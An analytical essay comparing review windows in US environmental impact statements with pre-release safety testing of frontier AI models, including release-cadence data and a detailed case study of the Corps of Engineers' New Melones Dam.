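# Time for internal review in environmental impact statements and AI model releases

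## How environmental reviews and model releases proceed, and how long each takes

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a United States law in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. These actions can include issuing permits and paying for infrastructure. When an agency expects significant effects, it writes an environmental impact statement (EIS), the most detailed kind of study under the law. An EIS usually takes years to complete.

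Before AI companies release a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest general capability available at the time, they review it by testing for dangerous abilities and behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic release new models every few weeks or months.

In both processes, specialists advise on a decision that someone else makes. In an agency, these are the environmental staff, including the biologists, hydrologists and planners who prepare or review the study. In an AI company, they are the safety staff, who run the tests and advise on release. Specialists who have three years to make their case may change more decisions than those who have three weeks. But a long review does little for a biologist who joins at the end of it, or whose agency can go ahead whatever she writes. Mistakes are also easier to correct in software that a company can withdraw the next week than in a dam. Separating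 the effect of review length from these other factors first requires knowing the steps in each process and what the published durations measure.

### From notice of intent to record of decision

The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that advises on NEPA, names four milestones in an EIS: the notice of intent, the draft, the final statement and the record of decision.

The agency issues a notice of intent to announce that it is starting an EIS and to ask the public for comments on the likely effects, alternatives and other relevant information. Staff then study the proposal alongside a reasonable range of alternatives, and they must identify any resources that the action would commit irreversibly. The agency publishes the result as a draft for comment by the public, states, tribes and other agencies, and it generally responds to the substantive comments before publishing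 the final EIS. The Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025), an overview written for Congress, notes that the agency does not have to change the study to satisfy any of the comments. Finally, the agency states its decision in a record of decision. Lawsuits usually target this document because courts treat it as the agency's final action.

For decades, the Council on Environmental Quality's regulations set this sequence for the whole government. The Council rescinded them in April 2025, and its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the removal final in January 2026. According to the law firm Pillsbury, agencies now follow their own procedures. The four milestones therefore describe how agencies worked in the years the duration figures cover, and an agency may now arrange some steps differently.

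Most federal actions don't get a full environmental impact statement. If an agency expects no significant effects, or is unsure whether there will be any, it writes a shorter study called an environmental assessment. If the action is of a type that normally has no significant effects, the agency can apply a categorical exclusion without writing either document.

The environmental staff of the lead agency, which is in charge of the EIS, work in the middle of the sequence. Sometimes they write the analysis themselves. In other cases, the company seeking the permit or a state or local government prepares the documents, and the staff review them because the agency remains responsible for their content. Specialists in other agencies contribute through consultation, since the lead agency must obtain comments from any cooperating agency with jurisdiction over an effect or special expertise in it.

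Once the study is done, an agency's deciding officer, rather than the staff who worked on it, chooses among the alternatives, and the law leaves that officer free to choose a harmful one. The Congressional Research Service quotes the Supreme Court's statement that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". But an officer who goes against the staff's document does so on a public record, and a court can review whether the agency took a "hard look" at the consequences. How much these checks matter in practice varies a good deal from case to case.

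### From training run to launch

AI companies set their own release processes. The most detailed public account is usually the system card, in which the developer reports on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards.

A developer first trains a model on very large amounts of text and other data, then trains it further to shape how it behaves. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Testers often work on a checkpoint because they do not have time to wait for the finished model. The drawback is that customers get a version that has been trained further than the one tested.

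OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an idea of what the testing covers. After chapters on training and on use inside the company, it reports tests of how the model handles harmful requests, whether users can trick it into bypassing its safeguards, how often it makes things up, and whether it respects restrictions while it works. Two outside evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and Apollo Research, contributed tests of its alignment, meaning roughly whether it behaves as its developers intend. The card then assesses the model under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own scheme for grading dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists three areas under that heading before it turns to safeguards: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve AI. The order of the chapters does not show when each piece of work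 was done, and much of it can go on at the same time.

A company can use a model for consequential work before deciding to sell it. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of agents, running an earlier version of Fable 5.2, that moved a critical production service from one programming language to another. There are then at least two decisions to review: whether to use the model inside the company and whether to release it to customers. Even if safety staff are involved early in the release decision, the company may have already decided to use the model internally.

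Developers can also launch a model in stages. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and dates the worldwide rollout of GPT-6 in ChatGPT to 7 October, 34 days later. It released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November and promised access to a larger approved group over the following weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. A staged launch lets staff learn from the first users before the rest get access, a chance that an agency pouring concrete does not have.

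Safety staff advise on release, and the company decides. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" under its own framework. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) recounts. Reviews under NEPA are somewhat similar. A federal agency often studies a project that it wants to build or approve, and the specialists who examine the project work for that agency.

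The larger difference is when outsiders can read the analysis. Agencies have typically published a draft EIS while the decision was still open. OpenAI dated its system cards for Astra and GPT-6.2 3 September and 17 November, the days those models launched. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who studies these cards closely, published his reading of the GPT-6.2 card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), on 21 November, four days after customers got the model. Except for outside evaluators with early access, outsiders can comment on the analysis only after the company has decided to release the model.

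### The review window

The time that matters to staff is the review window, which runs from the day they can first examine a project or model (A) to the day someone makes the decision on it (D). The whole process runs from its official start (S) to D. The review window is therefore D − A, and the length of the process is D − S. The two are equal only when A and S fall on the same day, and there is no particular reason why they should.

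If an EIS takes 26 months and the record of decision follows nearly three months later, a hydrologist who is on the team from the notice of intent has about 29 months to examine the project. A specialist elsewhere in the government who first sees the project in the final EIS has less than three. If a company takes six months from the start of training to launch, and its safety staff get a usable checkpoint after two, they have four months to test the model. That is more time than the second specialist has, even though the whole process is about a fifth as long.

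Reviewers can also get access before the review officially starts. If an engineer asks a biologist about two possible routes for a road before the agency has announced anything, the biologist has more time than the whole published process allows, and she can raise concerns while changing the route only means redrawing a line on a map. The same goes for safety staff who have a say in what a model will learn before the training run begins.

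The decision date, D, is also hard to determine. A record of decision and a model launch both have dates, but the officer may have made up his mind a year earlier, and a company that has promised customers a model by a certain week has already partly decided to release it. A window calculated from documents is therefore an upper limit on the time in which staff could have changed anything.

### How long an impact statement takes

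The official statistics measure something close to D − S. The fullest set is in the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (January 2025), which covers 1,903 final EISs. The Council measured the time from the notice of intent to the final EIS and grouped the statements by the year agencies finished them.

| Year of final EIS | Median time from notice of intent | Finished in two years or less |
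|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.6 years | 24% |
| 2020 | 3.0 years | 30% |
| 2021 | 2.5 years | 39% |
| 2022 | 2.8 years | 41% |
| 2023 | 2.5 years | 33% |
| 2024 | 2.2 years | 41% |

The median time to complete an EIS fell from 43 months to 26 over five years. The Council attributes part of this drop to recent reforms and investment and expects further reductions, though it concedes that many recently completed studies began before the reforms. The two-year limit that Congress added to NEPA in June 2023 cannot have done much to shorten a typical 2024 study, because a final EIS published in mid-2024 after 26 months would have begun in spring 2022.

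Agencies finished 118 of the 1,903 studies (about 6%) within one year and another 424 in between one and two years. More than 70% took longer than two years, and a small number took more than ten, including 15 that took between 13 and 14. These long reviews pull the average well above the median, so the same data can produce an average of four or five years and a median of two or three. From notice of intent to record of decision, the median for 2021 to 2024 was 2.5 years and the mean was 3.8.

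Those months include periods when no one is working on the review. Work can stop because an applicant runs short of money, or because Congress or another agency holds it up. Agencies have not consistently recorded these pauses, so the Council on Environmental Quality could not subtract them. In June 2025, the Council sent Congress a list of reviews that had missed their statutory deadlines over the previous two years. The list omits reviews that finished on time, so it cannot be used to calculate a median, but agencies had to give reasons for the delays. One entry is an environmental assessment by the Army Corps of Engineers for a highway project on Interstates 495 and 270. The Corps started in January 2024 and had nearly completed the assessment when it put the request on hold because of litigation. It expected to finish in September 2025, eight months past the deadline. The total would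 be about twenty months, including time spent waiting for a court.

The Council also left out every EIS that it knew an agency had withdrawn or cancelled. This makes sense for a study of typical durations, but it makes the data less useful for judging influence, since they exclude projects that an agency dropped because its own biologists found a serious problem. The 1,903 reviews all reached a final statement, so their length cannot show how often a review stopped a project before that point.

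After the final EIS, agencies took a median of 2.8 months and a mean of 5.3 months to issue the record of decision. The Council's rules required them to wait at least 30 days in most cases, so agencies usually took considerably longer than they had to. The Council reads this as a sign that something other than the environmental analysis delays decisions, which seems right. The extra time may be useful to the staff, but only if the deciding officer is still listening to them.

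Environmental impact statements are a small minority of reviews. The Council estimates that about 99% of NEPA analyses are environmental assessments or categorical exclusions. The evidence for the exact percentage is a bit thin, since the Council cites a 2011 overview of projects under the 2009 economic stimulus law and a Department of Transportation report on that department's own actions, but nobody seems to dispute the general picture. For assessments, the middle level of review, the Council gives one figure, an average of 9.6 months for transportation assessments that agencies both began and finished between 2021 and 2023. This method favors the agencies because it leaves out assessments begun in those years but still unfinished at the end of 2023.

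Newer numbers are scarce, and the Council on Environmental Quality's list of publications has no later report on EIS durations. The best recent addition, the Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, September 2026), covers only energy. It uses a machine-readable government collection of more than 120,000 NEPA documents. Of roughly 32,000 energy-related reviews, 91% were categorical exclusions, which take days or weeks. When agencies wrote an EIS for a low-carbon technology such as wind, nuclear power or transmission lines, the median time from initiation to decision was 33 months. For solar projects, it was 21 months.

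Part of the variation comes from work done in advance. An agency can write one broad EIS for a whole programme and then "tier" from it, so that the later study of a single site relies on the broad one's analysis. The median tiered EIS took 593 days, compared with 1,087 for an ordinary one, although the samples are small and the 593 days exclude the time spent on the programme study. A specialist on a tiered EIS has less time to review the project but may have had a chance to review the programme earlier, when the agency was still choosing where such projects could go.

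The dates behind these figures come from the text of the documents, and many are missing. Zapatka and Landau give 10 months as the median for all low-carbon environmental assessments in one place, but 421 days for ordinary ones and 734 for tiered ones in another. These medians almost certainly do not describe the same set of reviews. The low-carbon reviews run from about 2010 to 2025, so the 33-month figure cannot show whether the decline up to 2024 has continued. It is reasonably consistent with the Council's figure of 2.5 years to a record of decision.

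### How often one developer releases a model

OpenAI is a convenient example because it numbers its models in order. The dates up to GPT-5.5 come from a table kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The dates for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's list of releases, and the date for GPT-6.2 is the one on its system card.

| Model | Release date | Days since the previous one |
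|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 |

The median gap is 56 days and the mean is 58. Nearly all the gaps are whole weeks because OpenAI launched every model except the last on a Thursday. The gaps show no clear trend. The two shortest were in the winter of 2025–26, and the last three were all at least eight weeks. The final gap would have been different if OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra as planned.

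The choice of which models count as main models is partly subjective. GPT-5.3 Codex was a model for programmers, and without it there would be a single gap of 84 days between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. One could also count everything that OpenAI released in the autumn of 2026. Between Astra and its successor, it released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. Including these would divide the 75 days into gaps of 19, 7, 27, 10 and 12 days.

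Anthropic has released models at a similar pace. According to the dates in the Epoch AI table, the gaps between its Opus models from 4.1 to 4.8 were 111, 73, 70 and 42 days, and Claude Fable 5 came 12 days after Opus 4.8, on 9 June 2026. Both companies released a model on 5 February 2026. Anthropic's *Announcements* list Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, eight days before GPT-6.2.

The last and least eventful stage of an EIS, between the finished study and the signed decision, typically takes 2.8 months, or about 85 days. Seven of OpenAI's eight gaps were shorter.

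### Sixteen leaders in one impact statement

Epoch AI has also measured the pace across the industry with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score. In July 2026, Epoch AI published an analysis of how long each model had held the highest score. GPT-4 held it for 352 days from March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. From then through June 2026, the top position changed hands 17 times, with a median tenure of about seven weeks. The longest tenure after GPT-4's was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1.

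The median EIS of 2024 took 26 months, or about 791 days, which is about 16 times the typical tenure of 49 days. The median EIS of 2019 took 43 months, or nearly 27 times that tenure.

If an agency had issued a notice of intent on the day Claude 3 Opus took the lead and had then needed exactly 26 months, it would have published its final EIS on 29 April 2026. Six days earlier, GPT-5.5 Pro became the sixteenth model to take the lead since the notice.

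The lead often changes by a small margin, because Epoch AI ranks models by their best-estimate score and counts any increase. GPT-5 led for 61 days with a score of 150.00, until GPT-5 Pro overtook it with 150.48. Both are OpenAI models, and the margins of error of their scores overlap almost entirely. If only statistically significant increases counted, several models would have led for somewhat longer. Some releases never take the lead, such as GPT-5.1, which scored slightly below GPT-5.

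The comparison also uses the slowest kind of environmental review. An ordinary categorical exclusion takes days or weeks, so the typical NEPA review probably takes less time than OpenAI takes between main models. The contrast between years and weeks is fair only for the 1% or so of federal actions that get an EIS. Those may be the right ones to compare with a frontier model, given what people fear from both, but that is a judgement about stakes, which review times don't measure.

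A more serious difficulty is that the 26 months covers an EIS from beginning to end, while the seven weeks is only the time between one finished model and the next. That interval, whether a tenure or a release gap, can be short even if each model takes years to make. By the measure used for OpenAI, federal agencies completed a final EIS about every three days (1,903 in fifteen years), but that doesn't mean they had only three days to study each project.

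OpenAI's 56-day gap between releases is the same kind of figure. The development of successive models overlaps. In autumn 2026, for example, GPT-6.1 Sol came out a week after GPT-6 Sol, and it is very unlikely that anybody trained and tested it in that week. The gap therefore doesn't show how long a model takes to build or how long safety staff have to review it. They may get a checkpoint of the next model long before the current one launches, or only a few days before its own launch, and the release dates would be the same.

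The gap between releases affects how many models staff must review at once. If each model's review window lasts W days and a new model comes out every G days, staff have on average W/G models under review at the same time. Agencies completed about 127 final EISs a year, which took between three and a half and four years on average, so they must have had something like 450 to 500 in preparation at once, spread over dozens of offices with different specialists. An AI company has fewer models under review but may have to assign the same people to all of them. With a twelve-week window and a launch every eight weeks, a safety team always has at least one model to review, and half the time it has two.

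## The New Melones Dam and environmental staff in the Army Corps of Engineers

The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams, levees and harbours for the federal government alongside its military work, had been planning the New Melones Dam in California for more than 25 years when NEPA took effect on 1 January 1970. As with many Corps projects, Congress had approved the dam and engineers had largely designed it before anyone had to write an EIS. Randolph and Ortolano's *Effect of NEPA on the Corps of Engineers' New Melones Project* (1975) traced how the new law affected the project. If slow planning alone gives environmental staff influence, they should have had a lot of influence over this dam.

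### Planning before 1970

The dam stands on the Stanislaus River, which flows out of the Sierra Nevada into the San Joaquin. After floods in 1938 and the early 1940s, the Corps proposed a flood-control dam, and Congress authorised it in 1944 with a reservoir of 450,000 acre-feet. (An acre-foot of water would cover an acre one foot deep.) Studies in the late 1940s favoured a reservoir of 1.1 million acre-feet. In 1958 the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that supplies irrigation water in the western states, proposed studying one of 2.4 million to supply a new canal. Local irrigation districts offered to build a 1.1 million acre-foot reservoir themselves, but Congress chose the larger federal reservoir in October 1962. The Corps would build the dam, and the Bureau would run it as part of its Central Valley Project.

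Biologists from other agencies did have some influence at this stage. Federal and state wildlife officials began sending the Corps recommendations in December 1959, under a 1958 law on coordinating water projects with wildlife protection. They proposed storing water to release for fish downstream and making wildlife protection one of the project's purposes, and Congress put both into the 1962 act. The Corps later set aside 98,000 acre-feet a year for the fish. It also raised its planned land holding from 14,000 acres to about 22,000, partly to make up for habitat the reservoir would flood. The officials had also asked for 3,400 acres of riverside habitat below the dam and protection for the gravel beds where fish spawn, but by 1970 the Corps had added neither to the project.

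The Corps started on access roads in 1966 and finished its general design for the dam in July 1967, but Congress cut the funding and the roads took until 1968. In June 1970, five months after NEPA took effect, the Corps began digging a $26 million tunnel that would divert the river and later serve as the power plant's outlet.

By then the river had become popular with rafters. Commercial operators first scouted it in 1962, the year Congress settled the size of the reservoir. Between 1966 and 1970, commercial rafting on a nine-mile stretch above the dam site grew by nearly 1,000%, and by 1971 the stretch was the most heavily used whitewater in California. Eleven existing dams on the Stanislaus regulated its flow and kept the rapids running all year. When full, the new reservoir would cover all nine miles. According to Randolph and Ortolano, the Corps did not grasp the whitewater problem until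 after it had broken ground on the tunnel.

### Who prepared the impact statement

The Corps's Sacramento District began its environmental analysis in early 1971. It circulated a working paper in October, published a draft EIS in December and finished the final EIS in May 1972. The process took less than a year and a half, which was quick by the standards of later decades.

District staff relied heavily on older studies of fish, wildlife and water quality. They did two small studies of their own, one on water temperature below the dam and one on secondary effects, which a student intern wrote up. Outside consultants did more of the new fieldwork. They surveyed plants and animals, searched for a rare salamander but found none in the project area, and looked for another stretch of river that could replace the lost rapids. The National Speleological Society, an organisation of cave enthusiasts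 and scientists, studied the caves free of charge.

Colonel James Donovan, who ran the Sacramento District from October 1970 to July 1973, did the most to shape the review. He pushed for an extensive analysis and encouraged his staff to work with local conservationists. When the statement was not ready in March 1972, he delayed bidding on the main dam by four and a half months so that his staff could finish it. Randolph and Ortolano attribute the extent of the Corps's response largely to him.

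An environmental planner's standing could depend a good deal on which colonel commanded the district, and Donovan commanded his for less than three years of a project that took more than thirty. For *The Decision Process of the Civil Works Function*, Galloway (1974) visited or wrote to all 36 district offices and found significant differences in how well they performed. Galloway was a Corps colonel himself and thought that most criticism of the agency was invalid or overstated, so his finding of uneven performance is fairly credible.

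The staff also had to answer every comment they received, from government agencies as well as the public. Some comments contradicted each other. The Bureau of Reclamation (USBR) complained that the working paper was too objective, while a rafting association complained that it promoted the Corps's interests. The Corps replied to the association, "USBR says exactly the opposite so we must be doing a good job."

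The working paper drew 129 comments, and the Corps acted on 84% of them by revising the document or studying the matter further. The draft EIS drew 201, and the Corps acted on 40%. Randolph and Ortolano attribute part of the drop to timing. They say that by December the Corps was further along, knew better what it wanted and was less open to suggestions. Yet staff had about two months to deal with comments between the working paper and the draft, and about five between the draft and the final statement. The percentages make it difficult to argue that the extra months helped much, but they don't isolate the effect of timing, because the second batch may have contained harder demands or repeated points that the Corps had already rejected.

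### What the review added

Randolph and Ortolano trace three changes in the project to the environmental review. All three are mitigation, which here means adding something to make up for damage without preventing it.

The caves are the clearest case. The Corps knew little about them until the Speleological Society reported that there were seventy in the area and that the reservoir would flood ten. The Society suggested buying land with other caves and protecting them, and the Corps began planning the purchase. When one of the ten turned out to house a unique species of harvestman (a relative of spiders, also called a daddy longlegs), the Corps arranged to move the animals to caves above the waterline. Donovan's testimony at a later hearing suggested that nobody would have done the cave study without the EIS.

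The second addition was a kayaking run on four miles of river below the dam. Consultants had found no suitable replacement for the rapids upstream, so the Corps brought in an Olympic kayak coach and other experts to test the lower river at different flows. They thought it would be adequate for recreational kayaking if the Corps provided access and modified two rough falls. The Corps admitted that this only partly made up for the loss of nine miles of rafting. Some of the credit belongs to the review, and some to the 130,000 people who had signed a petition and to a senator, a congressman and Governor Ronald Reagan, who had all urged the Corps to do something about the loss.

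The largest addition was a plan for the fifty miles of river between Goodwin Dam, downstream of the site, and the San Joaquin. The Corps would acquire land or rights over land there to protect riverside habitat and spawning grounds, keep the channel clear for floods and give the public access to the water. An early version covered 8,000 acres at an estimated cost of $11.5 million. The wildlife agencies had been asking for much of this since about 1962. Jack Bernard, a planner in the district's Environmental Resources Branch, told Randolph and Ortolano that NEPA was a necessary influence in getting it carried out.

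These were real gains, particularly the last one. But a biologist who thought the Corps should build a smaller reservoir, or none, got nothing from the review.

### Why the reservoir stayed the same size

The final EIS covered alternatives and their effects in six pages. One problem was that nobody could say what the extra water was for. The Bureau's canal was in doubt by the early 1970s, and the Bureau had not named another use. When reviewers asked how the water would be used, the Corps referred them to a further statement that the Bureau was to write before the dam began operating. Without a known use for the water, it was difficult to show whether a reservoir half the size would be enough.

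Many planners in the district also thought that the full-sized project was the best one for the site, even allowing for the loss of whitewater. Their calculations made this easier to believe. The Corps did not count the loss of rafting as a cost, and irrigation, power and recreation on the new lake accounted for more than 70% of the annual benefits. It predicted about four million recreation days a year at the lake, although there were twenty other flat-water recreation areas within 75 miles. In *Social Impacts, Politics, and the Environmental Impact Statement Process*, Friesema and Culhane (1976) single out the Corps's recreation forecasts as numbers that readers usually could not check, because its impact statements did not explain how it had arrived at them.

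Even if the environmental staff had convinced Donovan, he could not have shrunk the reservoir on his own. He could approve a kayak run, but he lacked the authority to change the reservoir's size, the most important subject of the staff's document. The 1962 act made the dam an integral part of the Central Valley Project, and a smaller dam would have supplied little water to the project. The Bureau controlled how the dam would operate. The Corps had already spent $10 million by 1970, mostly on planning, and $43 million by the end of 1972. A 1.1 million acre-foot reservoir could not have used the new tunnel. Randolph and Ortolano thought the relationship with the Bureau was the strongest of these constraints.

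Randolph and Ortolano conclude that the review produced much new information about the project's effects but relatively little about the Corps's alternatives. Because planning was already so advanced, the information had little effect on the choice of project, and its main result was the mitigation.

### The court challenge

The Sierra Club threatened to sue in October 1971 if the Corps let the dam contract before completing the EIS. The Environmental Defense Fund, another national conservation group, sued in June 1972, a month after the final statement appeared. It argued that the statement failed to cover the effects of using the stored water and neglected alternatives, such as building a 1.1 million acre-foot reservoir first and enlarging it later if the water was needed.

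Donovan had called the EIS "the best ever written by the Federal government", but in court he admitted that it was incomplete because it left out how people would use the water. Judge Charles Renfrew told the defendants to re-examine their schedule so that the Bureau could supply the missing analysis. This led to a six-week delay in the contractor's notice to proceed and a promise not to start construction before March 1973. In November 1972 the judge ruled that the discussion of alternatives was adequate.

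The Bureau seems to have written its supplement almost entirely because a judge asked for it. The supplement covered seven areas where the water might go. The Bureau printed a response to every comment on the draft but used none of the information from the comments in the final version. A Bureau official told Randolph and Ortolano that the exercise added very little to planning.

The appeals court then halted construction with a series of temporary injunctions, but ruled for the Corps in November 1973. It held that once an agency has prepared an adequate statement, NEPA does not let courts decide whether an authorised project should go ahead. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The contractor had withdrawn his $81 million bid, and a year later he won the same job for $109.7 million. Opponents proposed a ballot measure to protect the river that would have ruled out the full reservoir,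 but California's voters rejected it by a margin of 6% in November 1974.

The litigation delayed the project by a year and cost it nearly $29 million, but it did not change the design. Randolph and Ortolano thought that the threat of a lawsuit mattered more than the rulings. The threat had been present since the analysis began, and the Corps apparently hoped that mitigation would reduce the opposition and keep the project out of court. A district information sheet from March 1973 supports their view. It cites the controversy and the court's continuing jurisdiction as reasons to proceed with protecting fish and wildlife on the lower river. The request for this protection was a decade old, and its supporters inside the district could now use the court's involvement to argue for it.

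### The Corps compared with the Soil Conservation Service

One dam with an unusually keen colonel is weak evidence about the Corps as a whole. *Agency Responses to NEPA* (Andrews, 1976) compared the whole agency with the Soil Conservation Service, a branch of the Department of Agriculture that helped farmers protect their land, built small dams and dug out stream channels. Each agency had a backlog of between 1,000 and 1,200 projects when NEPA passed. In October 1971 Andrews sent questionnaires to all the Corps's district engineers and to the Soil Conservation Service's chief official in each state. Between 75% and 90% answered, depending on the question.

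| | Corps of Engineers | Soil Conservation Service |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions to field offices | from 1970 | from mid-1972 |
| Impact statements on water projects by the end of 1971 | 435 | 87 |
| Authorised projects that NEPA affected in substance | 6% | about 6% |
| Share of these that were only postponed | over 60% | two-thirds |

The Soil Conservation Service responded to NEPA more slowly than the Corps, even though conservation was already its mission. It announced that NEPA reinforced that mission, and for at least two years it asked for no new money or staff. It reviewed its most controversial projects, those that altered stream channels, but adopted no new environmental criteria. Before 1973 or 1974, it kept draft statements from the public until the last stage of a project's review. The Corps treated NEPA as permission to do new things. Its director of civil works testified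 that the law had given it "the authority to spend money, time and effort in this field", where a project's economic return had previously decided everything. The Corps requested funds and personnel for the work and told its districts to consult the public early. By 1974 the Soil Conservation Service had written comparable rules and was training hundreds of its employees in ecology.

The Corps wrote five times as many statements, but the share of projects that changed was the same. Andrews concluded that both agencies had mostly changed their procedures. He thought the share might rise as they moved on to projects that had been less fully planned in 1970, but warned that it would then be harder to credit NEPA for the changes. The Corps changed its wider programme somewhat. It began studying urban wastewater in more than 26 areas, and in three projects it proposed buying flood-prone land instead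 of building flood defences.

Andrews attributes the difference in speed mainly to outside political pressure, and partly to the Corps's greater size and independence. Opponents sued the Corps six times in the first eight months after NEPA's enactment, and the Corps had lost at least eight cases by the end of 1971. Nobody sued the Soil Conservation Service under NEPA until late 1971, and its allies in Congress protected it from most other attacks. The Service changed course after it lost its first case, over Chicod Creek in North Carolina, and the traditionalist who ran its watershed programme retired.

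The survey answers fit this account. Corps officials attributed nearly three-quarters of their NEPA-related decisions to cancel, postpone or change a project to pressure from outside the federal government. In the Soil Conservation Service, such pressure influenced only 40% of postponements, while comments from other federal agencies played a part in 48% of them. Much of the pressure on the Service came from the fish and wildlife agencies, which had been fighting its channel work for years.

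Only 27% of the Corps districts that replied had faced a NEPA lawsuit, but those districts contained all of the cancelled projects and 55% of all those that NEPA had affected. They also reported putting more effort into their statements, by an average of 32% on controversial projects. Part of this pattern probably arises because people sue over the worst projects, which an agency is most likely to drop or delay anyway, so it doesn't prove that lawsuits made the Corps behave better. The answers are also the officials' own account of why they acted, and engineers may be more willing to attribute a change to a court than to admit that their biologists were right.

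### Corps projects that had not reached construction

In 1970 the head of the Corps told all his offices to encourage broad public participation in planning. *Can Organizations Change?*, a 1979 Brookings Institution book by Daniel Mazmanian and Jeanne Nienaber, uses five case studies to examine how district offices responded. Johnson's 1991 MIT master's thesis, *Future Infrastructure Responsibilities*, summarises the cases and adds its own assessments.

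Two of the projects did not go ahead as planned. Near St. Louis, the Corps began work towards the L-15 levee in 1967, met local opposition and held repeated meetings until 1973–74, when the state and local governments gave up on the project. In New Orleans, the Corps planned a ship channel that would have cut through an established neighbourhood and displaced several hundred families. The district held few public hearings during the 1960s and improved somewhat after the 1970 instruction. In 1976, sixteen years after the project began, the executive branch told the Corps to find a less disruptive plan.

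A flood-control project on two creeks north of Berkeley, California, went much more smoothly. The Corps had studied the creeks for three years and decided in 1968 that the project was not feasible. It reopened the study in 1970 at the invitation of local planners, worked with residents and environmental groups, and by 1973 had a plan that everyone involved supported. In Cleveland, the Corps proposed spraying treated wastewater onto farmland and other open land outside the city's watershed. More than sixty meetings failed to win over the people who lived there, and local leaders picked a less effective plan that kept the waste within the city's watershed.

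None of these projects had gone as far as New Melones. The Corps lost the money it had spent planning L-15, which Johnson treats as a serious cost, but it had no half-built levee to abandon. The creek project had even less to abandon, since the district was returning to something it had just rejected. How far each project had gone probably explains the outcomes better than the number of years does. The New Orleans channel was in planning for sixteen years and New Melones for more than 25. In both places the engineers had settled on a plan before the public became heavily involved, but stopping the channel wasted no construction.

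In Johnson's summaries, residents, local governments and campaign groups changed the outcome, and the Corps's own environmental specialists hardly appear. The cases are therefore stronger evidence that a district could change its plans than that its biologists caused the change.

### Why outside critics helped the staff

The specialists could still have gained influence more gradually. In Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?*, Eric Biber, who specialises in public lands law, describes how this might happen. An agency that builds dams employs civil engineers, who may not care much about fish. NEPA requires it to study the effects on fish, so it hires fisheries scientists. They bring their own values along with their skills, and over time the whole agency takes fish more seriously. Biber says that one scholar saw this happen at the Corps and the Forest Service. He does not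 name the scholar, but Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a well-known study of the same two agencies, concluded that impact statements did affect agencies' decisions.

Biber's mechanism depends on giving the agency time to change, rather than giving each review more time. A fisheries scientist hired in 1971 could not reopen a 1962 decision about a reservoir's size, but he might be present when the district began planning its next dam. The mechanism could also explain why Andrews found so few changed projects in 1971 while later writers were more favourable. A survey less than two years after the law took effect would have covered mostly old projects and very new staff.

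An agency can hire specialists and still ignore them, but outside critics probably made that harder. Friesema and Culhane had read several hundred impact statements and commented in about a hundred reviews. They thought the statements were poor science, at least on social effects. In one, the Forest Service overstated the demand for a ski resort by 600% because of an arithmetic mistake. Yet they considered the process very effective politically, because agencies had to publish their reasons and then print other people's objections next to them.

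This changes the position of a specialist inside the agency. Before NEPA, a planner at the Corps who objected to a dam could write a memo, and his superiors could ignore it. Afterwards, he could warn them that the Sierra Club would raise the same objection in public and that a court might delay the contract. At New Melones, that warning would have been accurate. Andrews goes further, saying that no agency had made a substantial effort to carry out NEPA without effective outside pressure.

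A drawback of this pressure is that staff worried about a lawsuit have reason to write whatever will hold up in court, and courts mostly check whether the statement is complete. The Bureau's supplement on New Melones met that standard but didn't improve anything.

### Whether slow planning helped

Slow planning helped the environmental side at New Melones in a way unrelated to analysis. Congress was short of money for the project in the late 1960s. With full funding, the Corps might have been well into the main dam by January 1970, leaving less for NEPA to affect. Circumstances also changed during the delay: between 1962 and 1972, rafting on the Stanislaus grew from almost nothing, and the canal the Bureau had expected to build came into doubt. If the Corps had waited until 1972 to choose the size of the reservoir, it would have had much better grounds for choosing a small one.

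But the Corps and Congress made the major decisions early and spent the remaining years building on them. Comparing the dates with the start of the environmental analysis in early 1971 makes the order clearer.

| Decision | Date | Distance from the start of the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the reservoir | October 1962 | more than 8 years before |
| General design | July 1967 | about 3½ years before |
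| Start of the tunnel | June 1970 | more than 6 months before |
| Contract for the main dam | December 1972 | nearly 2 years after |

The people who wrote the EIS arrived eight years after the size of the reservoir was decided, so they had no time to review that decision. They had nearly two years to review the dam contract, but by then the only thing left to decide was when to sign it. The review made a difference to the lower river and the caves, which were still open questions.

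The wildlife officials of 1959 had just under three years before Congress acted, far less time than the project spent in planning overall, and they got water for fish written into the law. By contrast, the requests that the Corps left out in the 1960s sat for about ten years and advanced only when NEPA and the threat of a lawsuit gave the Corps a reason to act.

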